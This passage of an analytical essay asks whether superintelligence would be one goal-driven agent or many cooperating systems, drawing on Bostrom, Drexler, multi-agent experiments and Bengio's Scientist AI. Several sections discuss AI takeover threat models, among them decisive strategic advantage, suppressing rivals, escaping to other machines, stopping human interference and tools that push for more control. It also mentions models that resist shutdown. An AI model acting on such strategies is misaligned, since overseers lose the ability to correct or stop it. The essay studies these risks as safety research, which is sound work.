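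Yudkowsky and Soares reply that selecting a system for competence gives it the missing goals. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on their book's website, they explain that by "wants" they mean only that a system reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. This is close to what an as-if goal requires, and it doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

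In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to favour the ability to predict the results of actions and choose accordingly, for the same reason that natural selection tends to favour it in animals. A fixed routine works only until something interferes with it. Small improvements in this ability help, so it can develop gradually. They compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plan a trip she has never made. They also describe the digger wasps that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. A wasp would leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside, and if Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and checked again. One wasp did this forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

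*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* predicts that harder tasks will strengthen the effect. It says a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, but a cure for ageing would probably require an AI that is persistent, strategic and goal-oriented. Developers could try to train a passive system instead, but *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* notes that laboratories have already retrained models that seemed lazy, because customers want the work done.

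The resulting wants need not match what the developers were training for. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but those people evolved desires for other things, such as hot meals, sharper axes and attractive partners, and people later invented birth control. Soares (2023) argued in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an AI must robustly pursue some target to do well at long tasks, but not necessarily the target its developers chose. An AI trained to cure diseases might develop a goal of its own by coming to value something that merely went along with curing diseases during training.

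### Whether competence is enough

Soares made the stronger claim that success at long tasks and wanting, in this behavioural sense, are more or less the same thing. He argues that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to work out a full plan in advance. A biologist cannot write down ten years of experiments today, because each one depends on the results of those before it. Anyone or anything that completes a long task therefore has to keep steering towards the goal as surprises arrive.

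The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on the post that people could ask a system, after every surprise, which action would now do most to achieve X. Its answers would adapt to each obstacle, but it would advise just as well on achieving Y if asked, so what it "wants" would change with the question. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, so Christiano accused Soares's side of switching between two meanings of "want".

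Others in the discussion answered that the model and the program that keeps questioning it together form a system that pursues X. That is true, but X is still an assigned goal, and the system stops pursuing it when the program stops asking questions. Another commenter suggested that a model able to design a fusion power plant from scratch might have to anticipate obstacles and revise plans internally, much as an agent does. That is possible, though planning within an answer does not require a goal that lasts beyond that answer.

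Competence at long tasks is therefore good evidence of as-if goals, at least while a task lasts. For a system to have goals of its own, training must also leave it with something it carries from one task to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a plausible candidate in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*. Sable, the fictional AI in their book, learns during training to seek knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. These habits would help with nearly every task, so training could reinforce them repeatedly. They resemble Bostrom's instrumental goals, except that the system would have acquired them directly rather than deduced them from a final goal.

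But a collection of habits is not one overriding goal. The comparison with evolution also suggests a mixture of goals, since people ended up with many desires that often conflict. One commenter on Soares's post compared many human desires to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they are not, without trying to perpetuate itself. Another replied that the owner's deeper goals, such as money and status, do persist. Both descriptions fit people fairly well. A system with a similar mixture might still protect itself and gather resources, but it would have less reason to keep its goals fixed, because Bostrom's argument for doing so works best for a system with one clearly identified top goal. The most plausible account of how AI could acquire goals therefore makes the single-minded pi calculator less likely.

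### How goals could lead to unity

A loose collective could become one mind if its parts grew more closely connected, as Bostrom imagined the internet might. AI systems have advantages over human organisations here because, according to *Superintelligence 5*, copies of a digital mind could have the same goals, and some kinds of digital mind could share memories. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that software agents able to swap memories and download skills might become a "functional soup" rather than a society of separate persons. It might then make more sense to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, a thousand pi calculators working together would be one agent. But sharing memories would not by itself produce shared values, and the instances that negotiate for rival manufacturers would remain opponents.

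The other way to get a single mind is for one system to prevent any rival from emerging. In 2003 Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled, since it could persuade other agents, block them or kill them. He also thought the change from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. He later called a sufficient lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of his book, explains this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

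Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how much the leader's power grows before the next system arrives, as *The Polarity Problem* notes. If capability doubles every *T* months and the second system follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>. With a six-month gap, the factor is 64 if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 if it doubles every year. The argument is much stronger for someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

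Christiano made a similar point in the reading group. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take over. Grace added that until an AI project does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must then be advancing about as quickly. Another participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men each. Others replied that epidemics and local allies had helped the Spaniards greatly. Christiano still agreed that a very fast increase in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else.

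In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argued that slower growth might be enough. He had in mind growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a one-year lead would be like a lead of 10 to 100 years during the Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reported an important flaw in one of his main arguments and offered an improved version.

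Even an enormous lead would not suppress rival systems unless someone used it to do so. A system with no goals of its own would have no reason to, although its owners might. The first-mover argument therefore assumes that the system will be an agent and concludes that there will be only one, so it cannot support that conclusion for someone who doubts the assumption.

### A singleton need not be one mind

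In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. He thought a singleton could plausibly arise if some group gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up.

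However, the term "singleton" describes who rules, not how a mind is built. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed and enforced it. A singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world government that licensed the market of vaccine-design services and could shut down any of them would be a singleton, but not a single mind. A superintelligence could also be one fully integrated agent without being a singleton, if it shared the world with several equals.

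The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because Bostrom's 2012 paper uses the phrase "superintelligent singleton" for a superintelligent agent without significant rivals. In that definition, the single mind comes from the word "agent". In 2005 he judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. His reasons included a trend much older than computers, the growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and multinational bodies.

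## The case for many cooperating systems

Bostrom saw the growth of political organisation as a trend towards a single decision-making agency, but Evans and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that each past jump in intelligence came from a new kind of society, while individual brains stayed much the same. Language let each generation start from what the last one had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues expect the next jump to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

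This history is good evidence that a collective can far outperform its members, but weaker evidence that AI must develop the same way. People had to pool their intelligence through speech and writing because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy its contents into another, whereas engineers can do both with software. Evans and colleagues also compare the coming change to the major transitions in evolution, but some of those transitions produced a single individual. Animals, for example, descend from single cells that lived independently, and an animal's cells now form one organism, usually with one brain. The case for many systems therefore needs a reason why capable systems would stay separate.

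### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed explanation. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the tasks that AI systems perform for clients. He calls these tasks services and builds his model, Comprehensive AI Services, in three steps.

First, most services are bounded. A translation system takes in a text, returns another text and stops. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for his own argument. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a very high level can go with a goal limited in time, scope and resources. The agent that wanted as many digits of pi as possible had a reason to escape, but a service that has to deliver the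 first million digits by noon, using as little computation as possible, would only waste resources by copying itself to another machine.

The second step is that services can build other services. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms and devising tests. Separate systems can do these tasks, because the tasks are only loosely connected and none requires competence in everything. AI can therefore improve recursively without any system rewriting itself. A development service can produce a better translator and remain unchanged. The translator need not be able to learn either, because developers can train its successor centrally on data from every copy in use. Drexler compares such a fixed system to a brilliant scientist who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug, but whom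 we would still call intelligent.

Third, Drexler regards general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. A set of services that could produce any new service on request would therefore be generally intelligent, even if each service had a narrow job. He describes this capacity as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". Suppose a health agency needs a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus and no existing service can design one. One service could interpret the request, another propose a new design system, others train it and try to make it fail, and another monitor it in use. Together they might outperform every human laboratory, even though none of them had the goal of protecting the public.

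Drexler thinks the case for expecting such a set of services to behave like one agent is extraordinarily weak. Even if each service consistently maximised its own utility function, there is no standard way to add those functions together, and some services would have opposing jobs, such as proposing plans and criticising them. He also argues that a client can take a question to one service or to its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single entity. This argument is weaker than he suggests, since a customer can also choose between two branches of the same bank. The services could still act as one agent if they coordinated their answers. Drexler argues that fixed systems can't negotiate with each other or adapt to each other's purposes, which is plausible for a translation system but less so for agents that keep memories and exchange messages.

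Drexler's model has held up only in part. He expected efficient development to strip out abilities that a task did not need. He wrote that an efficient translation system, for example, would never plan a vehicle's path. But the leading language models now translate, write code and plan routes with the same weights, because training on a wide range of material produces many skills. His distinction between a service and the system behind it still holds, since one model can provide thousands of bounded services. However, services that share a model have more in common than the separate products he had in mind.

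Drexler also argued that highly autonomous general agents would offer no compelling value once people had AI services, and that competition would not force leaders to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can evaluate advice. Someone who wants a business to run itself might disagree, because an owner has to keep ordering bounded services but would not have to keep instructing a system that pursued profit for years. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and that combined services could amount to a unified agent. Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. The prescriptive part could still be good advice even if developers ignored it.

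### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to the arrival of AGI. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. The agents would pass each task to the one with the best skills or tools for it, and break up any task that none could handle alone.

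Their example is a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results. The group can produce the report, although no single agent could. However, a general model with a search engine and a code interpreter could now do all four jobs, so the example depends on which tools each agent has.

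The economic argument for a patchwork is that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, is too expensive for most tasks. Suppose a request costs 100 cents on the frontier model and 10 cents on a specialist, and finding the right specialist costs 5 cents. If the specialist fails one time in five and the frontier model must then redo the work, the average cost is 10 + 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 35 cents, almost two thirds less than using the frontier model alone. But if the frontier model's price falls to 20 cents and the other figures stay the same, the patchwork costs 19 cents on average and saves only 1 cent per request.

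Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even then, but the saving may not cover the cost of routing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. Specialists benefit from falling costs too, and the newest frontier model may stay expensive, so cost alone is not enough to predict how specialised AI will be.

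One of the paper's supporting points is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that agents could not complete long tasks, because most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent that can finish a long job has less need to delegate parts of it.

A patchwork AGI could also arrive without anyone noticing, since there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that teams of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable, closely connected groups form. The network might become general gradually, as skills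 accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at assigning work.

The main criterion is hard to apply because whether a member could have solved a task alone depends on how much time, memory and equipment the tester allows it. The closely connected groups also pose a problem for the distributed view, because a network that consolidates around a permanent core is becoming more like one system.

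### Markets and fleets

Genewein and colleagues extend the idea from AGI to superintelligence and describe two ways to organise the agents. In a market, agents with different skills and incentives would coordinate through prices and auctions, and the economy might solve problems that no participant understood. In a centralised fleet, the agents might all be copies of one system, sharing information quickly. A human chief executive depends on layers of managers because nobody can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to all of them. Genewein and colleagues ask which form will arise in which circumstances, and do not expect either to win everywhere.

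The difference between these forms matters more to the unity claim than the number of agents does. A superintelligence made of a million agents is not evidence against the unified-agent view if the agents are copies carrying out one plan, though whether they count as one agent depends on the criteria for group agency.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the variety that specialisation brings. Specialisation can also compound, because an efficient society can use the time it saves to support more specialists, such as Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. AI collectives might improve themselves in this way. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, perhaps just a different prompt for the same general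 model, and that the gains often come from parallel work.

The variety among cooperating agents can be shallow, as it is in Holos, a platform for millions of AI agents. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues for varied collectives from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm beats all others when averaged over every possible task. The theorem doesn't help that case, because it also applies to a collective of agents, which is itself an algorithm. The agents in Holos all start from one template. A language model writes each agent's role and personality, and the system then gives it tools and one of several underlying models. The designers had to add a procedure to stop agents with similar roles from choosing identical tools.

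### When teams beat a single agent

Experiments can partly answer whether dividing work among agents helps. For *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 experiments with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a hybrid of coordination and debate. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

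| Test | Team performance relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57 to 81 per cent better |
| Finding information on the web | From 35 per cent worse to 9 per cent better |
| Office tasks | From 11 per cent worse to 6 per cent better |
| Command-line tasks | From 19 per cent worse to 2 per cent better |
| Fixing software | 2 to 15 per cent worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39 to 70 per cent worse |

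In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a team with a coordinator, because the agents could look into different sources at the same time. Minecraft planning is sequential, so a team had little work to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

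Coordination also stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a test. Teams may still be useful as models improve, because people tend to give better models harder problems, on which a single agent's success rate may again be low. The statistical model that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted explains only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so 45 per cent is at best a rough guide.

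They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinator who checked the work reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination, not how often tasks failed. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding copies of the same model to a team at first raises performance and then lowers it, as repeated information and conflicting lines of reasoning outweigh the benefit of agents checking each other's work. In tests of logical reasoning, accuracy fell by 27.45 per cent for one model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the team grew from one agent to eight. The amount of text the team processed grew with the square of its size. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but 10,000 form almost 50 million, so agents in a team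 that large cannot all consult one another.

Sometimes one agent can replace a team, so a division of labour can exist inside a single decision-maker. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that a single agent with a library of skills performed nearly as well as a team while using much less text and time. This stopped working when the library held too many easily confused skills, though sorting them into a hierarchy helped.

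Kim, Gu and colleagues gave every arrangement the same amount of computing, which favours single agents in one respect. Their experiments tested only whether dividing a fixed amount of computing helps, not whether a large team can make good use of more computing than one agent, working step by step, could use in the time available.

### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues argue that even a single model is plural inside. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same bases. They then used another model to check the reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective,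 and disagreements that were later resolved.

The reasoning models showed these signs far more often, even after adjusting for the length of the text. Questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of perspective about 21 points more often. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while the ordinary model reached a wrong answer without correcting itself.

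There is also some evidence that the conversational style helps. When Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded small models only for accuracy and correct formatting, the models began to question themselves and change perspective. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. In a separate test, strengthening an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise made a model more accurate.

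This is reasonable evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weak evidence about how many minds are involved. Internal disagreement doesn't rule out a single mind, since people have it too. A novelist can write a quarrel between two characters, and a chess player can consider a move from her opponent's side. The voices in a model's reasoning address the same question and lead to one answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues count a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent because all its decisions come from one place.

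### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest public example of cooperation between AI agents is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

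OpenAI began on 1 September 2026 with groups of agents that all ran on one unreleased model and could send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version.

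Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. It also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had obtained a related result about the Euler equations by 15 August, and Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

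The Navier–Stokes run is strong evidence that a collective can be useful at a scale far beyond the small teams in the experiments. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would have taken one agent about 41 years at 100 tokens a second. They also sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 for each of 10,000 agents, too few for every agent to have written to every other. A proof suits this method because many agents can explore different approaches, most can fail without doing any harm, and a computer can check the successful one.

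How much the collective added is less clear. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a smaller group that had the same total budget, and its model was improving during the run. The company says a step change in the model's performance helped inspire the project. We also don't know whether one agent could have found the proof with enough time, which Tomašev and colleagues' criterion would require us to know.

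The case is no better as evidence for a single mind. The agents shared a model and a problem, but OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents around and decided which ideas to pass on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The groups worked towards opposite conclusions, as a single mathematician might by trying to prove a theorem in the morning and refute it in the afternoon. No group had anything to gain from another's failure. A better test of unity would be to give copies of one model assignments that really conflict, such as winning the same contract for rival manufacturers, and check whether they secretly helped each other.

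### Whether integrated systems would win

Even if superintelligence began as a loose network, competition might favour tighter systems. Kim, Gu and colleagues note that a single agent can consult everything it has seen and done, while members of a team must compress what they know into messages and may lose something important. Copies of one model can also share what they learn directly, by combining the changes that training makes to their weights, whereas unrelated systems in a market would have to rely on messages, much as human firms do. Genewein and colleagues list this direct sharing among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with more computing power.

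Variety also helps because ten thousand copies of one model may share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would add little confidence. This mattered less for the Navier–Stokes proof, which a separate program could check line by line, than it would for a vaccine whose rare side effects appear years later. A health agency might sensibly pay more for a second opinion from an unrelated model. But a central planner could get second opinions too, by keeping several different models under its control.

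Separate ownership may be a stronger barrier to a single unified system than inefficiency. Two drug companies with different shareholders would not merge their AI systems merely because the combined system would be 20 per cent better at designing vaccines. Each would want to keep its data secret and its system under its own control, and competition authorities might forbid the merger anyway. But inside each company, managers would have good reason to replace a loose collection of services with a closely coordinated fleet. Competition could therefore produce several highly integrated, competing systems, which fits neither a single mind nor Drexler's pool of narrow services.

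## The case for superintelligence without goals of its own

Drexler kept the goals of AI small by dividing the work among bounded services. Other researchers think even a single general system could be superhuman without any goal beyond its current task. Some say only that such a system is possible, while others want developers to build it instead of agents.

### Bostrom's four types

In his 2014 book, Bostrom sorts advanced AI into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly pursuing long-range objectives. A tool is a system that its makers did not design to pursue goals. A health agency could ask an oracle which of two proteins would make the better vaccine. It could order a genie to develop a vaccine against a new virus, and the genie would stop when it finished. A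 sovereign told to keep infectious disease low would carry on for years, deciding for itself which viruses to work on.

An oracle therefore needs little autonomy and a sovereign needs a great deal. Tools don't fit on this scale of autonomy, because a system can lack goals and still be free to act. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the example of an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers and writes popular books about them. It works unsupervised but isn't trying to bring about any particular outcome. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be an agent that can act only by answering questions.

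None of the four needs a goal of its own. Genies and sovereigns need goals, but people could assign those goals, and the guide points out that an AI with an ordinary office job could count as a sovereign. Bostrom also thinks each type could more or less imitate the others. A genie can answer questions on command, and an oracle can write a plan for someone else to carry out. The types differ more in how people would control them than in what they could eventually do.

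Yudkowsky had already objected that even an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn and pick one answer from a vast number of possibilities. A person who reads the time from a watch doesn't notice any goal at work, but only because the brain does so much in the background. He is right that answering hard questions takes a great deal of optimisation, but the oracle may be optimising only the answer, just as a chess program searches through millions of positions without trying to secure another game. This becomes worrying only if the oracle starts to treat the outside world as a means to better answers.

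### Tool AI and the problem of search

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that people could use even very powerful AI as a tool. He criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded, for neglecting this option. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no utility function that it seeks to maximise. *Tools versus agents* quotes his view that both a tool and an agent calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it in a form that people can understand, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

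This arrangement keeps the superhuman calculation and leaves the decision to people. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. People could choose the second, but most bad plans would be harder to recognise. A real plan might have thousands of steps, and a readable summary would have to omit most of their effects. According to *Superintelligence 15*, previewing a plan helps mainly when the system suspects that some feature of it might bother people. If the system doesn't know that they care about a side effect, it has no reason to mention it.

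Bostrom's objection concerns the calculation itself. A powerful search returns whatever scores best, which may be something its makers never had in mind. In one experiment he describes, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that seemed indispensable. It found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A more sophisticated search might also plan what data to gather and how to use its computing time. If its plan included acquiring more computers and stopping people from interfering, the search would behave like an agent even though nobody had built it as one.

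Whether this could happen depends on what the search covers. An algorithm that only compares circuit diagrams cannot evaluate a plan to take over a data centre, however long it runs, but one that searches everything a system with internet access could do next might well evaluate such a plan. Bostrom's objection therefore applies to tools that choose their own actions while they look for an answer, and much less to a system that only assigns probabilities.

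Even a tool that works as intended may recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan will make good use of everything its owner controls, including the AI. If a health agency asks how to stop an epidemic, the tool might therefore advise the agency to put it in charge. This can happen even if the tool doesn't want power. The agency can refuse, but if the advice is sound, more people may die as a result, and a neighbouring country may accept the same advice.

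### A model of many characters

Language models seem to be an existing example of general ability without goals. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a simulator of many characters. It will continue a prosecutor's speech by arguing for conviction and a defence lawyer's by arguing for acquittal. The characters have goals, but the model does not share them, just as the laws of physics govern both a fox and a rabbit without having the goals of either.

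Bengio, Cohen and colleagues agree in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a model trained to match human text is not goal-directed. But developers usually train it further to follow instructions and earn good ratings, which typically gives it goals. Even without this further training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and act on the model's prediction of what a person with that goal would write. Companies sell models that have had the further training, so the simulator account describes those models less well than it describes models trained only to match human text.

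The account also has trouble explaining superhuman ability. If someone asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a model that predicts human writing should give the kind of answer a person would write, and no person knows a cure. Bengio and colleagues think imitation could still lead beyond human ability, because a model learns from nearly all authors at once, can use software tools and can run as millions of communicating copies. But developers have also relied on rewarding models for successful series of actions. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* links this training to a rise in the best score on a test of real software problems, from 2 to 71.7 per cent during 2024. The training that adds ability may therefore also give models goals.

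Imitation can also be harmful. People lie, flatter and fear death, so a model that plays human characters may play one who resists being shut down. If the model has access to real computers while playing that character, the harm to victims is much the same whether or not the model has goals of its own.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI models, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI, which would try to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that people could lose control of an AI in the most feared ways only if it had all three. They plan to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to giving probabilities.

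They define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. An image classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class of image twice the weight of another has a very small one.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of what caused the data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how simple it is. Every extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* by averaging over the theories *T*:

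P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(*T* | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

Suppose one theory of a new vaccine has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a 1 per cent chance of serious side effects, while another has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a 21 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 21 = 7 per cent. If the health agency rejects any vaccine with a risk above 5 per cent, it will reject this one. A system that used only the more likely theory would have reported 1 per cent, and the agency would not have rejected the vaccine.

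The averaging also helps keep preferences out. Each question has only one correct probability given the data and the initial weights, so a perfectly trained system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to pursue. Users can also ask it to suppose that someone will delete its answer unread, so that influencing the reader plays no part in the calculation. It also treats "someone wrote that *X*" and "*X* is true" as separate claims, so it can learn from an author's threats or boasts that such authors exist without adopting their aims.

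### The safety argument of 2026

A real neural network only approximates the correct probabilities, and a hidden goal might survive in the errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a formal argument. The argument requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which the system learns from fixed data and is not rewarded for what happens after it answers. The system can still learn to predict consequences, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without earning more when it rains.

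They illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If a predictor publishes any probability of a rise between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with a hidden goal of getting the number to 10 could announce a 75 per cent chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was above. Its predictions would be perfectly accurate and would still bring the number to 10. But the setup treats up and down symmetrically, so a predictor with no goal for the number should give a rise from 3 the same probability as a fall from −3. It must therefore give even odds at zero, where a predictor steering towards 10 would have to favour a rise.

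This condition rules out steering towards 10 but not towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It also describes an ideal predictor. Bengio and colleagues require only that the training be symmetrical, because a partly trained system will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. They therefore need a separate argument that those errors are unlikely to add up to something dangerous. Their main theorem is:

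P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with roughly the same error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. One of their examples is a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They say the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. However, the mistakes could easily have a common cause. A predictor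 that had learned one false rule, such as that lonely people always benefit from more time with a chatbot, might make thousands of them. The argument becomes much weaker if training tends to produce false rules like this one.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but those conditions are hard to establish. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. Tests could show that *R* is too large, but could not by themselves prove that it is small enough. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but have not completed an algorithm for it. The 2026 work therefore makes the proposal much more precise, but does not demonstrate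 that a frontier-scale Scientist AI works.

### Predictors inside agents

Accuracy alone cannot always determine what a predictor should say. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause depositors to empty it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep it open. Either forecast would then be correct. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to a scaffold, a surrounding program whose criteria must be explicit and open to audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) tries to remove discretion from this choice. It also suggests that the scaffold could release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision based on the highest plausible probability of harm.

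The scaffold can also supply any agency a task requires. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a program proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before anything happens. The combined system is an agent even if the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could create an agent, even by accident, with the kind of loop Christiano described.

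The goal of such a system is written in a program that people can read and change, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a model's weights. But the advantage lasts only as long as people can stop the program, since a computer worm can keep spreading even when people can read its instructions.

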